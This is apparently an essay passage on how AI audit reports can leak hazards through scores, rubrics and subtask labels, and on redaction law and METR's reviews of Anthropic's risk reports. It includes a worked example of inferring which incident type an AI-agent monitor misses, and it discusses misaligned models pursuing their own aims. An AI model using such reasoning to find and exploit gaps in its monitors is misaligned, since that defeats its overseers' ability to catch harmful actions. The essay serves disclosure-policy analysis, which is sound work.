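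A detailed grading rubric can reveal more of the withheld details. If a report shows that an answer met the criterion "tells the reader to remove the pendulum before moving the clock", the reader learns a step of the procedure. The rubric would reveal that step just as well without scores, because it describes what a good answer contains. To hide the procedure, the developer has to withhold the rubric, but can usually still publish the total score.

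A few hazard details meet the conditions. Suppose a question asks for the length of the clock's missing pendulum, and the developer reports that ten models gave an average answer of 27 centimetres, which was 2 centimetres too long. A reader can subtract the error from the average to get the correct length, 25 centimetres. The secret is a number, and the published error depends on it directly. The developer could prevent this by reporting only the share of answers that were within a centimetre of the correct one.

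Software flaws are an intermediate case. A hacking test has a yes-or-no variable for whether the model broke into a program. If the developer names the only program tested and reports a success, readers learn that the program has a flaw, but not where it is. This helps an attacker more than a similar hint about a laboratory procedure would, because the attacker can try attacks on a copy of the program until one works, while testing a guessed procedure takes materials, equipment and skill.

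| Condition | Race on a census block | Written instructions | Flaw in a named program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret is a variable in the records | Yes | No, the records hold only grades | Only whether the model found a flaw |
| The statistics depend on it | Yes | Only through the grade | Only on whether the attack worked |
| There are enough statistics | Yes, on most blocks | No number would be enough | One success shows that a flaw exists, but not where |
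| The reader knows the schema | Yes | Only if the developer publishes the rubric | Yes, if the developer names the program |
| The reader can check the answer | Yes, with a solver | Only by carrying out the procedure | Yes, on a copy of the program |

A withheld test question resembles the instructions. Its wording affects published figures only through the grades, and a reader who guesses the wording has nothing to check the guess against.

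### What the headings give away

The names of subtasks can help a reader, even though a solver doesn't use them. Suppose the clock test has four subtasks called dismantling, cleaning, bushing and regulating. A beginner might never have thought to look up bushing, which means relining the worn holes in which the wheels turn. The list would be just as helpful with every score blacked out. For a dangerous task, a list like this would show which steps the experts thought worth testing.

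A developer who is worried about what a breakdown of scores by subtask might reveal should look at the labels before the numbers. Calling the subtasks "stage 1" to "stage 4" removes the hint in the labels and keeps the scores, but readers can no longer judge whether the test covered the steps that matter.

The same conflict arises in STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. STREAM asks developers to state which ability each test measures and which threat it relates to, including the type of attacker and the kind of misuse. For full credit, developers must also explain why the test is a suitable measure. Readers can't interpret a score without these details. To handle the conflict, McCaslin and colleagues keep their sample text general. They name laboratory troubleshooting as a skill that an attacker would need, and say that the test does not specifically include pathogens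 that people have used as weapons.

The scores also show where the model does well. If a model scores 90% on three stages of a task and 20% on the fourth, someone planning the task learns to rely on the model for those three and find an expert for the fourth. They can also compare several models' scores to choose which one to use.

### When readers can test the model themselves

Once a model is released, hiding a profile that anyone with access to the model could produce is mostly pointless. Someone who wants to repair a clock will ask the model how without first looking up its score, and if the model refuses, a high score in an audit report will not change that.

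The one gap in direct testing is that a beginner can't grade the answers, which are fluent whether or not they are right. The developer paid experts to grade answers, and the published score is the average of their judgements. From a score of 90%, the beginner can learn that about one answer in ten is wrong, but not which ones.

Outsiders also can't test every version that appears in a report. Developers often test copies with some safeguards switched off, and McCaslin and colleagues ask them to specify which safeguards were active. Some reports cover models that the public can't use. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on unreleased models and refers to one model only as "Model 2". For such models, the report may be the only evidence outsiders have. But an attacker who can't use a model gains little from knowing what it is good at. That knowledge becomes useful only if the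 developer releases the model or someone steals it, and after a release the attacker can test the model directly.

The reply fails for facts about the developer's own defences, which questioning the model would not reveal. Suppose a developer stages 200 incidents, 50 each of four kinds, to test the system that monitors its AI agents. The monitor catches 98% of each of three kinds and 66% of the fourth, or 90% overall. Anyone trying to evade the monitor would want to know which kind it tends to miss, so the 66% figure is itself the hazard. If the developer withholds it but publishes the overall rate and the other three rates, a reader can calculate it, as with any missing subtask score.

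The developer could instead publish the overall rate of 90% and the lowest rate for any kind, 66%, without naming that kind. Readers would then know how weak the monitoring is at its weakest point, without attackers learning where that point is.

### The mosaic effect

Some clues are useful only when combined with other documents. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model worked out how to open one of six padlocks, but doesn't name any of the six. An earlier paper by the same evaluator lists the six brands it uses in its tests. A month after the audit, one of the six manufacturers recalls a padlock. A reader with all three documents can guess which lock the model opened, but not how.

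This is the mosaic effect, which lawyers usually call the mosaic theory. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) describes it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering. Separate items of information may be of little or no use to the person who has them, but gain significance when combined.

The idea entered American secrecy law through disputes over what the government must release. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but its first exemption protects national security information classified under the president's rules, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) explains. In 1978, in *Halkin v. Helms*, a federal appeals court compared modern intelligence gathering to building a mosaic. Officials could then argue for withholding a document that was harmless on its own because a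 foreign agency might combine it with others. Just Security reports that the government has used this argument increasingly often since the 11 September 2001 attacks.

Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that nobody disputes the theory as a fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen considers the theory essentially valid but objects to how agencies have used it. He argues that their claims are often impossible to disprove, go too far and invite abuse, so judges should examine them more closely.

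Pozen told WNYC Studios that the government had lost only one freedom-of-information case in which it relied on the mosaic theory. In that case, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of a power to search property without immediately notifying the target. One case can't establish a general rule, but it shows that the mosaic argument is not automatically enough to keep aggregate numbers secret.

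*Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) concerned a request for FBI records on how the bureau applied the mosaic theory to records requests. An appeals court overturned a ruling in the FBI's favour because the bureau had not sufficiently explained its decisions about which files to release.

The mosaic effect is harder to guard against than reconstruction. A developer can check for reconstruction by having a solver work out what all the figures in a draft determine together. But the mosaic effect depends on everything other people have written about the same test, which the developer can't list in full, and on what they will write later. In the padlock example, the decisive document did not exist when the evaluator published the audit.

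A developer could use the mosaic effect to justify withholding almost anything. Any score might reveal a hazard when combined with some other document, and no critic can prove otherwise. A developer with a good case should be able to name that document and explain what the two reveal together. If the explanation is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent reviewer.

### The lack of known cases

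No one is known to have worked out a dangerous procedure, a hidden test question or a software flaw from the scores in an AI audit report. The lack of known cases is weak evidence by itself, as it was for the census, because a successful attacker would have no reason to announce it. A better reason to expect no cases involving procedures or test questions is that the scores don't contain that information.

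Experts on misuse also seem to worry mainly about content. While drafting their standard, McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity specialists and changed or removed criteria that the specialists thought might be sensitive. Their examples of information too dangerous to publish are detailed accounts of how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, of how to carry out a critical part of an attack, and of little-known facts about particular pathogens. A score fits none of these descriptions, but they warn that hazards could arise in places they have not marked, and mention "attention hazards", where a report does harm by drawing a malicious reader's attention to something.

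### Rules for leaving things out

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, from the relevance of the threat to the interpretation of the results. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. McCaslin and colleagues drew on comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

A developer loses no points for omitting sensitive details if the report includes a statement from an independent body that has seen them. The developer may black out most of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. For full credit, it must also state whether the sample is typical. The standard's own blacked-out example includes a note that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty, so readers learn its relative difficulty without learning anything about the procedure.

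*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from the spring of 2025 with the standard. It notes that several companies already share many details of their tests privately with outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes, and argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reasons for it allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

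Under this law, public safety would easily justify redacting a procedure but would seldom justify redacting a score, because the score doesn't reveal the procedure. A developer could still claim a score as a trade secret, but that claim is unrelated to hazard.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, similarly allowed "appropriate redactions" in the public copy of a developer's safety protocol. State officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

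METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information. SB 53's exception for descriptions of redactions that would themselves reveal too much is therefore reasonable, but a developer could also use it to say very little.

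### What readers lose

The clearest example of what public readers miss when details are withheld comes from METR's review of another part of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. They worked only from the internal version, which included examples Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

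The reviewers still thought the claim was probably correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Without the review, people who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to know they were wrong.

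Anthropic may have had good reasons not to print the examples. But a developer that can't describe its failures can usually still publish how many incidents its monitor missed, how serious they were and how long they went unnoticed. Such figures reveal almost nothing about how an incident happened, and they would have given readers a more accurate picture than they got without them.

Vague wording can have a similar effect. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's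 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both phrases fit a factor of 1.97, but "not yet by a factor of 2" would also fit 1.3. Readers had good reason to care about the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

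The evidence behind a conclusion can also contain mistakes that a summary leaves out. When METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. It accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

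Much of what Anthropic withholds is not hazardous in the way a weapons procedure is. For the November study of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Helping competitors may be dangerous if rapid progress is dangerous, but it is also bad for business, and readers of the redacted study can't tell how much each reason mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow progress. Readers therefore have to trust METR's finding that nothing it saw would slow progress.

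*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so Anthropic lets outside evaluators see it and publish their reasoning. Anthropic has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR keeps the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The November study includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

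These statements help readers judge how far the public evidence supports a conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore rely on its published evidence much more than on the November study's, and they learn this from one sentence that reveals no secrets.

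Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside review can't replace published evidence. Cotra points out that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid development, can contribute only if they can see the evidence. Publication also lets people judge whether an evaluator was careful or too friendly to the company, which they can't do from a verdict alone.

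Cotra acknowledges that some redaction is unavoidable and that METR itself did not publish its prompts or code for an earlier investigation. Mowshowitz would also have liked fewer redactions in the November study, but was willing to accept them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the study. He suggests that Congress ask for the full version, by subpoena if necessary.
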